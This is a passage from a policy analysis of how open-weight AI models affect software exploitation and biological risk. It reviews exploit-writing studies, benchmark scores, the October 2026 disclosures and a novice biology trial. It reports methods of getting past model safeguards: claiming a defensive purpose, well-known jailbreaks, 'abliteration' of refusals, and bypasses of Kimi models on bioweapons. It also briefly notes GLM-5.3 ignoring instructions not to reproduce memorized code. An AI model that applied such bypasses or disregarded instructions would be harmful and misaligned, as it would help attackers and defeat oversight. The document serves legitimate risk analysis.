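| 1 month | None | 55% | 82% |
| 1 month | 5 months | 34% | 1% |
| 12 months | None | 85% | Almost 100% |
| 12 months | 5 months | 75% | Almost 100% |

A head start helps defenders most when they find and fix flaws quickly. If discovery is fast and protection takes a month, the head start cuts the attackers' chance of success from 82% to 1%. If protection takes a year, it makes almost no difference.

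### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the two sides search independently, but two people who use the same AI model may well find the same flaws in the same order. The more alike the two sides' tools are, the more a head start for defenders matters. If both sides always find a flaw after the same amount of searching and start together, attackers can use every flaw until its fix arrives, whereas if defenders start earlier by more than the time a fix takes, every flaw is fixed before attackers find it.

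Real programs also have many flaws. If a program has 40 and attackers have about a 1% chance with each, they have about a 31% chance of getting at least one in time. That figure overstates the danger when an attack requires two or more flaws together, as attacks on modern browsers often do. The stock of flaws may also be finite, as Garfinkel and Dafoe assume. Defenders would then have fewer left to find each year, unless programmers added new flaws as quickly as defenders removed old ones.

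Defenders have an advantage with new code because its developer sees it first. A developer who checks every change with a capable model before release can find flaws before attackers do, even if attackers have the same model. This is a good argument for wide access. But the developer has to fix those flaws before the release, and the advantage doesn't extend to the many flaws in code that is decades old.

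The calculation also leaves out what attackers can learn from a defender's fix. A public fix shows which part of the program was wrong, so attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. Their rate may then rise sharply just as the defenders' delay begins.

### Anthropic's test of published fixes

An N-day is a flaw that is public but that some users have not yet patched. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. In the past, attackers often needed weeks of expert work to turn a fix into an exploit. The destructive WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch. The security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020 and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

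*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do. Xiao and colleagues chose 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Mozilla had published these fixes a median of 19 days before it released the versions of Firefox that contained them. Xiao and colleagues consider this fast, since companies often take weeks or months to repair their software.

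Each model received the public fix, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but had no internet access. It first had to crash the old version without crashing the fixed one, to show that it understood the flaw. It then had to write an exploit that could read a secret file on the old version only.

Claude Opus 4.5 triggered the crash for 2 of the 18 fixes, the newer Opus 4.8 for 11, and Mythos Preview for 14. The gap was wider for working exploits. Mythos Preview wrote eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 wrote two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and Opus 4.5 none. In Anthropic's comparison, the first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox came out.

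Xiao and colleagues also measured consistency by giving the three best models 50 attempts at each crash. Mythos Preview succeeded every time with seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so with only one. So two people with Mythos Preview and the same fix would often both succeed. This is only indirect evidence that they would find the same unpublished flaws.

The researchers repeated the test with 21 flaws in the core of Microsoft Windows. Its source code is not public, so the models had to work from the finished program, which is harder to read. Mythos Preview still caused the right crash for 18 of the flaws. It also wrote eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. None of the other models wrote one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview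 caused crashes with 13 of those.

Keeping source code secret therefore gives less protection than it used to, at least against the strongest models. But Anthropic tested its own models with their safeguards switched off, so customers might not be able to get the same results. The Firefox exploits attacked only the JavaScript component, running by itself. An attack on a Firefox user would also have to get past the browser's other protections.

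### Epoch AI's test with an open-weight model

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch AI researchers Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model that anyone can download, produced working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. For each version, the model could use only what was public when that version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published for the next one. The researchers tested a complete attack, in which opening a prepared web page in Firefox would have given the attacker files from the user's computer without any clicks.

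The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total, most of it on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment without an internet connection. Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, who could afford the $1,000 but probably not all the preparation. An organised criminal group could afford both, and would pay for the preparation only once.

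The six successes were also not fully independent. The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with a second flaw that was not yet public. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect this to make similar attacks harder. A seventh attempt might therefore have failed, or the model might have needed to find another flaw to use instead.

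GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI also spent around $100,000 on that attempt. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since an attack with better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. Their experiment also can't show how much of the difference comes from Chrome's defences and how much from the test setup.

No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the experiment. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, but say they otherwise behaved as a real attacker would.

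The two studies are hard to compare directly because Epoch AI attacked the whole browser and gave its model more time. Still, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April partly because it was good at writing exploits, and just over six months later an open-weight model could attack real versions of Firefox from start to finish. This is strong evidence that publishing capable weights helps attackers.

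It is weaker evidence that attackers gain more than defenders. Mozilla could run the same model on each fix before publishing it, and first release the fixes that the model can turn into exploits. Epoch AI's work also led to the repair of a flaw that Mozilla might otherwise have missed. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how open-weight models affect the overall balance.

An exploit is also only one part of an attack. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that someone who has the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page that hosts it. Xiao and colleagues add that attackers have to choose targets and avoid detection. If these steps take weeks, saving a week on the exploit won't make the attack much faster. But they are unlikely to take that long for a criminal who already runs fake websites and only needs a new exploit.

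### Browsers and devices that people rarely update

Browsers are among the easiest programs to defend in this way, because they download updates automatically and users only have to restart them. Mozilla and Google now release updates every week. Suppose Mozilla publishes fixes on random days and includes all of them in the next weekly release. The average fix would then be public for three and a half days before the release that includes it. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit could finish before the release for about 71% of the exploitable fixes, and one who needs 12 hours could do so for about 93%.

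Weekly releases therefore shorten the 19-day gap considerably, but they are still too slow to close it. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them. This would remove most of the attackers' lead on browsers, but volunteers could no longer check the fixes before release, and that checking is one of the advantages of open-source development. Ament and colleagues also advise developers not to publish fixes at the same time for flaws that attackers could combine.

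Even after a vendor releases a patch, users need time to install it. With Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices, and the service forces them to restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this fairly fast. A company could install everything on the first day, but a faulty update can stop important systems from working. Anderson cites research showing that it is rational for many customers to wait for this reason. If attackers need only hours, companies have to weigh the risk of a bad update against a much greater risk of attack than before.

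Defenders are in the worst position with devices that people rarely update. Xiao and colleagues give industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices as examples. The owner of an industrial system may be able to stop it only during planned maintenance, and the owner of a medical device may have to wait for its manufacturer to update the software. The researchers expect these devices to become even more exposed as exploits become cheaper, though they did not test any such devices.

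In the calculation, attackers are almost certain to win against a device that takes a year to update if both sides find flaws quickly. Many such devices are better protected than this suggests, because attackers can't reach them directly. A hospital can keep an old scanner on a separate network, so an intruder would first have to break into a computer with access to it. This protection doesn't depend on the manufacturer and works even against flaws nobody has found. A cheap camera connected directly to the internet has no such protection, and its owner may not know it needs any.

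Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of flaws would be a more lasting solution than patching them faster. Developers can rewrite important parts of their software in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and add protections that make whole classes of exploits fail. This would help new devices more than old ones, since a manufacturer that no longer sends small fixes is unlikely to send rewritten software.

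Withholding a model's weights only delays an attack on a camera that nobody will ever update, unless the owner replaces the camera or disconnects it from the internet in the meantime.

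## What happened after models skilled at hacking were published

Anyone has been able to download GLM-5.2 since June 2026, Kimi K3 since July and GLM-5.3 since about the end of August, so people can now check predictions about such models against what has happened. There are plenty of test scores, but they show only what a model can do when a researcher sets it a task. Whether publication has made people safer depends on what defenders have repaired with these models and what attackers have broken into with them, and there is much less evidence about either.

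### What the models can do

Many of the comparisons use ExploitBench, which the security company Bugcrowd launched in May 2026 with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It covers 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to CAISI, a model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. For each flaw, the model can reach up to 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's own code. The score is the percentage of milestones reached across all the flaws, so a model can score 30% without completing any attack.

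| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | US government |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK and US governments |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | US government |
| Leading American models in July | Closed | 76% | UK and US governments |

Small differences between these scores mean little, since GLM-5.2 itself scored 24% in the joint British and American test. The government testers also ran the closed models without the filters that ordinary customers face.

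According to NIST, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 as the open-weight model best at hacking, but it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models gained full control in 20. In the British institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

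The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other work because Moonshot may have trained it on answers from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. If so, the safeguards on closed models also slow open models trained on their answers. Those safeguards can't hold back a developer that trains its model on hacking directly. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise in controlled environments, according to Axios, and the company reports that the model solved 105 tasks in another exploit test, ExploitGym, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2 on the same budget.

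Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. The model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). If the two models were equally good, a gap of six or more would arise by chance about half the time. On an internal test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

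Published flaws are an imperfect test, because a model may have memorized details of them. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, according to The Straits Times. But Anthropic's researchers also used the model to look for unknown flaws, and in one session it found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the researchers gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

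Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter limits on Chinese developers, so it has reasons to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. Z.ai has a reason to make the model look capable, so the government assessment by CAISI is useful. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, cites CAISI's finding of 17 September that no open-weight model was more capable at hacking than GLM-5.3. CAISI also estimates that GLM-5.3 trails the leading American systems by about four months. This fits Anthropic's comparison of the model with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced just over four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

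Newer closed models are still well ahead. Irregular reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*, David Brumley of Bugcrowd warns against generalising from ExploitBench, since a model might do better or worse against a web application than against Chrome, which experts have examined for years.

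The findings on safeguards agree more closely. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, even when the testers used well-known jailbreaks, but it never refused to build exploits when CAISI stated no malicious purpose. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team also modified GLM-5.3 by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal pattern behind a model's refusals. Kumari reports that this weakened the refusals while the model still performed most normal tasks.

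### What defenders have done with them

The security company Hacktron tested whether open-weight models were good enough for its work finding flaws for customers. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini describe giving eight models the same tools and the code of Fider, a program that collects customers' suggestions. The models had to rediscover 15 flaws that Fider's maintainers had since fixed. One flaw allowed unlimited guesses at a sign-in code. The maintainers had published the fixes after each model's training cutoff, and the models had no internet access, so they could not look up the answers.

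The best closed models were only narrowly ahead. The evidence is limited because Fider is a small web application and Hacktron designed both the tools and the test. Still, Hacktron works for OpenAI, so it has little reason to favor open models. The researchers worry about losing access to a closed model. They also worry that its developer might add restrictions without telling customers, since a security team may not notice that its model has stopped looking for certain flaws.

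Z.ai makes a much larger claim, that it found 2,436 flaws in open-source software, but outsiders can't easily check this because most of the flaws were confidential when the company announced the total. According to My Big Plunge, Z.ai says that security experts reviewed the flaws and that 1,097 were of medium or high severity.

Two documented uses are more convincing because the people who reported them weren't selling the model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct a real break-in, and Epoch AI's attack on Firefox led Mozilla to fix a flaw that wasn't publicly known. But Epoch AI found the flaw in an expensive experiment meant to show what an attacker could do.

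Hacktron has had much less success with open models on difficult targets. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, the company says that open models are good at finding common flaws in websites, at a fraction of the cost of closed models. But when attacking Chrome or the software that separates virtual machines, they needed constant guidance and almost never produced a reliable exploit. A company with an ordinary website might get most of what it needs from an open-weight model, while people who maintain browsers and operating systems still have good reason to apply for access to a closed one.

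### The disclosures of October 2026

Five serious security problems became public between 16 and 23 October, and people soon called the month "Black October". The table is based on Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, which summarises what investigators had found by the end of the month.

| Affected product | Fix or block | Reported attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites | 21 October | Many attempts, and intruders took over 24 firewalls |
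| Brotli, a data compression program built into much other software | 21 October | Active attacks, but few details of successful ones |
| Plex Media Server, which streams people's own films and music | Early August | Attackers installed software that mines cryptocurrency |
| GitLab, which stores and manages source code | 21 October | None through this flaw, but attempts through an earlier one |
| Certificate keys of the company eMudhra, which vouch for websites | 17 October | None |

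The PHP problem, known as PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm, and even Japan's prime minister urged people to update. It consists of two flaws that let a stranger run commands on a web server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains that when PHP runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and jumps to its clean-up routine. Half-built data can remain in memory, and the clean-up routine treats it as complete. An attacker who controls this data can get PHP to run commands.

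PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying weakness for two years without recognising how serious it was. The organisation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. When the flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations on the internet were running versions the project no longer supported. The project released fixes for some of those versions, but GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that the fixes for PHP 8.1 and older came only as source code changes. Many owners had to wait for someone else to turn them into an installable update.

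No open-weight model started this wave of discoveries. Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security firm Calif, found the PHP flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, which he accessed through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Hacktron says researchers with access to leading closed models were behind almost every recent high-profile exploit, including the serious ones for GitLab. The October discoveries are therefore mostly evidence about vetted access, and would probably have happened even if Z.ai and Moonshot had kept their weights private.

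Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws within 45 minutes of their publication and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026). Amazon had recorded one attempt on a decoy server on 17 October, four days before publication, and doesn't know how that attacker learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked the details, or an attacker may have found the flaws independently.

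Far fewer attacks are known to have succeeded. In the best-documented campaign, intruders combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Check Point reported further attacks in several countries in November. But when Hacktron published its summary, the security company Wiz had not seen any complete PHP2Shell attack succeed on the systems it monitors.

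One reason is that an exploit for one PHP server rarely works on another. The way a server arranges its memory depends on its PHP version and settings, and the attacker has to work it out from the server's replies to web requests alone. Hacktron gave five models a working exploit and asked each to adapt it to a different server. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours for $100, and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six hours for $131. GLM-5.3 got the exploit to work on its own copy of the software but not on the target, even after 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed at the first step, getting the server to reveal part of its memory.

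Hacktron suspects that this difference helped to prevent mass break-ins, because criminals can use open models freely while the providers of closed ones watch for misuse. This is plausible, but it rests on a single test, and GLM-5.3 did manage complete attacks on Firefox for Epoch AI. Firefox was an easier target in one respect, because anyone can install the same version and practise on it, while a PHP attacker may not know exactly what the target is running. Hacktron also points out that criminals struggle to make money from stolen files, whichever model they use.

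People could adapt the exploit. On 24 October, a PHP user set up a vulnerable server with a Bitcoin prize, and a hacker broke in about 19 hours later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*. Hacktron considers the setup unrealistic, and so many people attacked the server at once that it kept crashing. Still, the break-in shows that four days after the fix, the owner of an unpatched server could not rely on the attack's difficulty for protection.

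### Whether more disclosures mean more harm

All of these flaws existed before anyone announced them. The one in GitLab had gone unnoticed for 12 years, according to CNews. But disclosure can set off attacks on people who haven't installed the fix, as happened with Plex. The company released its fix in early August, and Hacktron reports no attacks until a researcher published a detailed description of the flaw on 16 October. Attacks on people who still hadn't updated began the next day.

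Repairs went fairly well for PHP. The number of vulnerable machines Wiz could see on the internet fell by about 67% within a week. But nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine, and an intruder may need only one. Owners also don't always know what they have to update. For example, Palo Alto's firewalls use PHP for their management pages, but few people think of a firewall as a web server.

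Even careful owners can get a repair wrong. Alpine, a Linux project, meant to install a fixed version of GitLab but chose the one before it by mistake. After attackers targeted its server on 20 and 21 October, Alpine upgraded again, but the server was still vulnerable because GitLab includes the necessary change only in its official packages and Alpine had built its own. Alpine found no sign that the attackers had got in, but it rebuilt the server and reset every password to be safe.

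A rise in disclosures therefore mainly shows that people are searching harder for flaws. It becomes a sign of harm when attackers exploit the flaws faster than owners install the fixes, as happened in October with some firewalls and home media servers. For most affected systems, the known result so far is a lot of urgent repair work. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were under strain. He takes this as a sign that the system was working, but a hospital might have to wait for help if its incident team is busy elsewhere.

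### Why investigators rarely identify the model

If a criminal uses a closed model, its provider has a record of the requests and can search it. Such records allowed Anthropic to describe criminals and spies using Claude. Saxe cites those accounts in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Nobody has such a record when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine. Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that such an attacker has "zero visibility to any provider or defender".

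The victim sees only the attacker's commands, files and network traffic, and a command looks the same whichever model wrote it. Hugging Face learned what kind of model had attacked it only because OpenAI came forward. If the attacker had used downloaded weights, Hugging Face might never have found out.

Investigators can learn more if they get access to an attacker's servers. Dream Research, which uncovered the attacks on Palo Alto's firewalls, found signs on the attackers' servers that they had used AI-assisted tools, but it has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. The attackers may have had help from an open-weight model or a closed one, or they may have written the exploit themselves.

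There is clearer evidence that criminals are interested. Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security saw hackers in Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get past its refusals. Some told the model that they wanted to protect their company. This fits CAISI's finding that the model refuses mainly when someone admits to a malicious purpose. But Baker said many of the AI-written exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in real attacks weren't very good, because most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

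Baker spoke in June, before GLM-5.3 was released. Since then, the public record has probably understated the use of open-weight models compared with closed ones, because only the providers of closed models can look for misuse. A lack of attacks attributed to open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that few have happened, but it is also no reason to assume that an unexplained attack involved one.

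### Lambert's argument

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued in early autumn that critics had exaggerated the danger of open weights. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, yet more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He added that people who expected open-weight models to cripple computer infrastructure had made a testable prediction that seemed likely to prove wrong.

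On 25 October, after that month's disclosures, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026) whether they had been wrong. Five days later, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for that. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability without predicting disaster.

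What two quiet months can show depends on the prediction. Suppose that published models with this level of skill cause catastrophes at random, at some average rate. The chance of seeing none between the end of August and the end of October would be:

| Average rate of catastrophes | Chance of none in two months |
| --- | --- |
| One a week | 0.02% |
| One every two months | 37% |
| One a year | 85% |
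| One every ten years | 98% |

So the quiet months all but rule out a catastrophe every week, but they are only weak evidence against one a year. Someone who initially thought such models were equally likely to cause one catastrophe a year or none should now put the chance of none at about 54%. The evidence is even weaker if criminals need several months to learn to use a new model, as Baker's remarks suggest, or if spies have broken in unnoticed.

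The critics Lambert quotes made different predictions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in April that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software, and that it "would be chaos". If he meant chaos within weeks, the experience with GLM-5.3 counts against his prediction. Anthropic wrote only that the consequences "could be severe", and two months is hardly long enough to test that.

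Lambert also uses what happened with GLM-5.3 in the autumn to infer what would have happened if criminals had obtained Mythos in April. He assumes that the models are about equally capable, and Anthropic's ExploitBench results support him. Hacktron's test suggests that open models still struggle with harder attacks, though it compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5.1, a later model than the one Lambert had in mind. If Hacktron is right that this weakness has limited attacks, the calm is weaker evidence of what would have happened with Mythos.

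Defenders also had several months to prepare before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues credit Project Glasswing with giving defenders a head start. A leak in April would have denied them that time. This objection is strong for Firefox, where Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It is weaker for volunteer-run software, because maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Much of that software was nearly as vulnerable in September as it had been in April, and no visible catastrophe followed.

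Alex Stamos, who organised the June protest against the export order on Anthropic's models, gives Lambert's case some support. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws but not "the unbeatable cyber God" people made it out to be. If other models were nearly as good, a leak would have helped attackers less. But Stamos also said that Mythos was especially good at writing working exploits, the ability attackers would have gained.

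Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, thinks the greater danger is a private AI model that helps with every part of organised cybercrime, from breaking in to collecting payments. He argues that no single one of these jobs holds most criminals back, so help with all of them could change the business considerably, even if the model never finds a remarkable flaw. The result might be thousands of additional ordinary break-ins, which would be much harder to notice than a catastrophe and might show up only in crime figures a year later. But Saxe also believes AI has favoured defenders so far, because they have used it to remove many flaws and to monitor networks, according to ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*.

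Lambert was probably right that publishing GLM-5.3 would not cause immediate disaster, and right to become less confident about what comes next. The events of October were a poor reason to change his mind about open weights in particular, because the PHP flaws that caused the most alarm were found by an approved researcher using a closed model. Epoch AI's Firefox exploit is more relevant to his claim, although an exploit is only one step in an attack.

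Hacktron expects open models to get better at adapting difficult exploits. If they do, and the next flaw like PHP2Shell still leads to few successful attacks, Lambert's position will be much stronger. If attackers break into thousands of servers within days, the limits of open models at the time will look like the reason autumn 2026 was calm.

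## Biology and sexual deepfakes as harder cases

The claim that defenders need open weights comes from computer security and relies on three features of software. The tool that finds a flaw also helps to repair it, the repair can be quick, and one update can reach everybody who runs the program. Firefox has all three, while an old camera that nobody updates has only the first. Many organisations are in between. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI points out in The Next Web that a ransomware gang, which encrypts files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

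A developer also can't publish a language model for only one purpose. If it releases a model to help programmers with security, it also releases any information the model can provide about biological viruses, unless it filtered that information out of the training data. So even if open weights are good for software security, they could do more harm than good in another field.

### Amodei's claim about viruses

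In his July post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that biology strongly favours attackers. He writes that a sufficiently capable model may be able to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defence, by contrast, would take years even in the best case, which he takes to be Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines.

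The part of this claim about defence is based on experience. Moderna finalised its Covid-19 vaccine design within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took up nearly all the time in between, and people in poorer countries waited much longer for a dose. "Years" is therefore too long an estimate for the first doses in a rich country, but about right for the world as a whole.

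The half that concerns attack is a forecast. Amodei says only that models "may" become able to do this.

If he is right, none of the three features of software carries over. The work a model does to make a virus more dangerous doesn't also produce a vaccine. The two overlap somewhat, because knowing which mutations would let a virus escape immunity helps vaccine designers choose what to target. But while a software patch can be copied to a billion machines for almost nothing, somebody still has to test a vaccine on people, manufacture it and inject it.

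### Faster vaccines, earlier warning and DNA screening

Models may also speed up vaccine design, which is one reply to Amodei, but design took only days in 2020, so doing it in an hour would save little time. Better planning could shorten trials and manufacturing somewhat, but a trial still has to last long enough for volunteers to develop immunity and for side effects to appear.

Earlier detection would probably help more. Suppose infections double every week. Ten infections become about 82,000 in 13 weeks, so even a vaccine ready in three months would come after a large outbreak. But health officials who notice the outbreak at ten infections instead of a thousand gain almost seven weeks. A model could help them by searching for unusual patterns in hospital reports or genetic material from sewage, which would not require the ability to build a virus.

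Amodei's comparison also leaves out defences that work before anyone has a vaccine. Masks, air filters and isolation of the sick protect against many respiratory viruses, including new ones, just as a separate network protects a hospital's old scanner from flaws nobody has found. As Covid-19 showed, these measures are expensive to keep up for months and don't stop every infection, so they reduce the attacker's advantage but don't remove it.

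Suppliers of synthetic DNA can act earlier still, by comparing each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms and refusing orders that match. This screening only works well if nearly all suppliers do it, since a buyer can look for one that doesn't. A capable model may also help the buyer get past the screening. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tests this in a benchmark with three computer-based tasks, one of which is to design pieces of viral DNA that screening would miss.

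SecureBio ran the benchmark on OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Like other leading models, GPT-5.5 did better than the median human expert. It partly or completely refused in 23% of attempts at the screening task, but usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. Nobody ordered or assembled any DNA, so the result is a warning about one kind of screening and doesn't show that someone could obtain a virus with a model's help.

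In this area of biology, the defenders' argument applies much as it does in software. A supplier can run the same test on its own screening program, see what gets through, and fix the program within days. But there are far fewer suppliers than people who run vulnerable software, so a developer could give the suppliers access without publishing anything.

### A trial with 153 novices

Perhaps the best reply to Amodei is that the physical work remains difficult however much information a model provides. NTIA wrote in 2024 that information may not be the highest barrier to a biological weapon, because someone still needs the expertise and equipment to produce the pathogen.

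*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI lowers that barrier. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

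The participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus. This type of virus isn't known to cause disease, and doctors use it in gene therapy. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

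Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate.

So few participants succeeded that the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the experts they surveyed had also expected far more people to finish. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

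Other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The AI group also completed 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps at a higher rate. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result.

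The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot these errors. People who used the models more did no better at the cell task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

This trial could overstate or understate what bioterrorists could do. Real attackers would have a harder time in some ways, since the researchers provided an equipped laboratory, simplified the DNA task and didn't require participants to combine the steps into one project. But attackers might have more than eight weeks, years of training, or software that connects the model to laboratory robots. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

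The models in the trial are also old by now. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so participants had roughly the help they would get from a downloaded model of the same ability run without filters. In July 2026, CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025 that is newer than any model in the trial. People can therefore already download a model that is probably better than the ones the novices used, and we can't tell from the trial how much more it would help them.

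### Open-weight models and biology in 2026

GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 in biology and hacking. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused tasks in the hacking test, but that is not evidence that closed models refuse the same biology tasks.

A model a few months behind GPT-5.5 is very good at answering written virology questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed. GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test.

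Such scores are weak evidence of how much a model will help novices. Hong and colleagues, whose trial included no experienced people, chose their models partly for good results on this test, but the models made no clear difference to who finished. Trained virologists differ from novices because they can recognise a wrong answer and already have the manual skills. SecureBio thinks that GPT-5.5 probably gives novices limited help because it tends to discuss concepts but withhold practical detail, but that it may still help experienced people see where a project will get stuck.

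CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. It did not check whether the answers were correct. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of two of Moonshot's Kimi models, which then discussed biological weapons and offered ideas of their own. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work.

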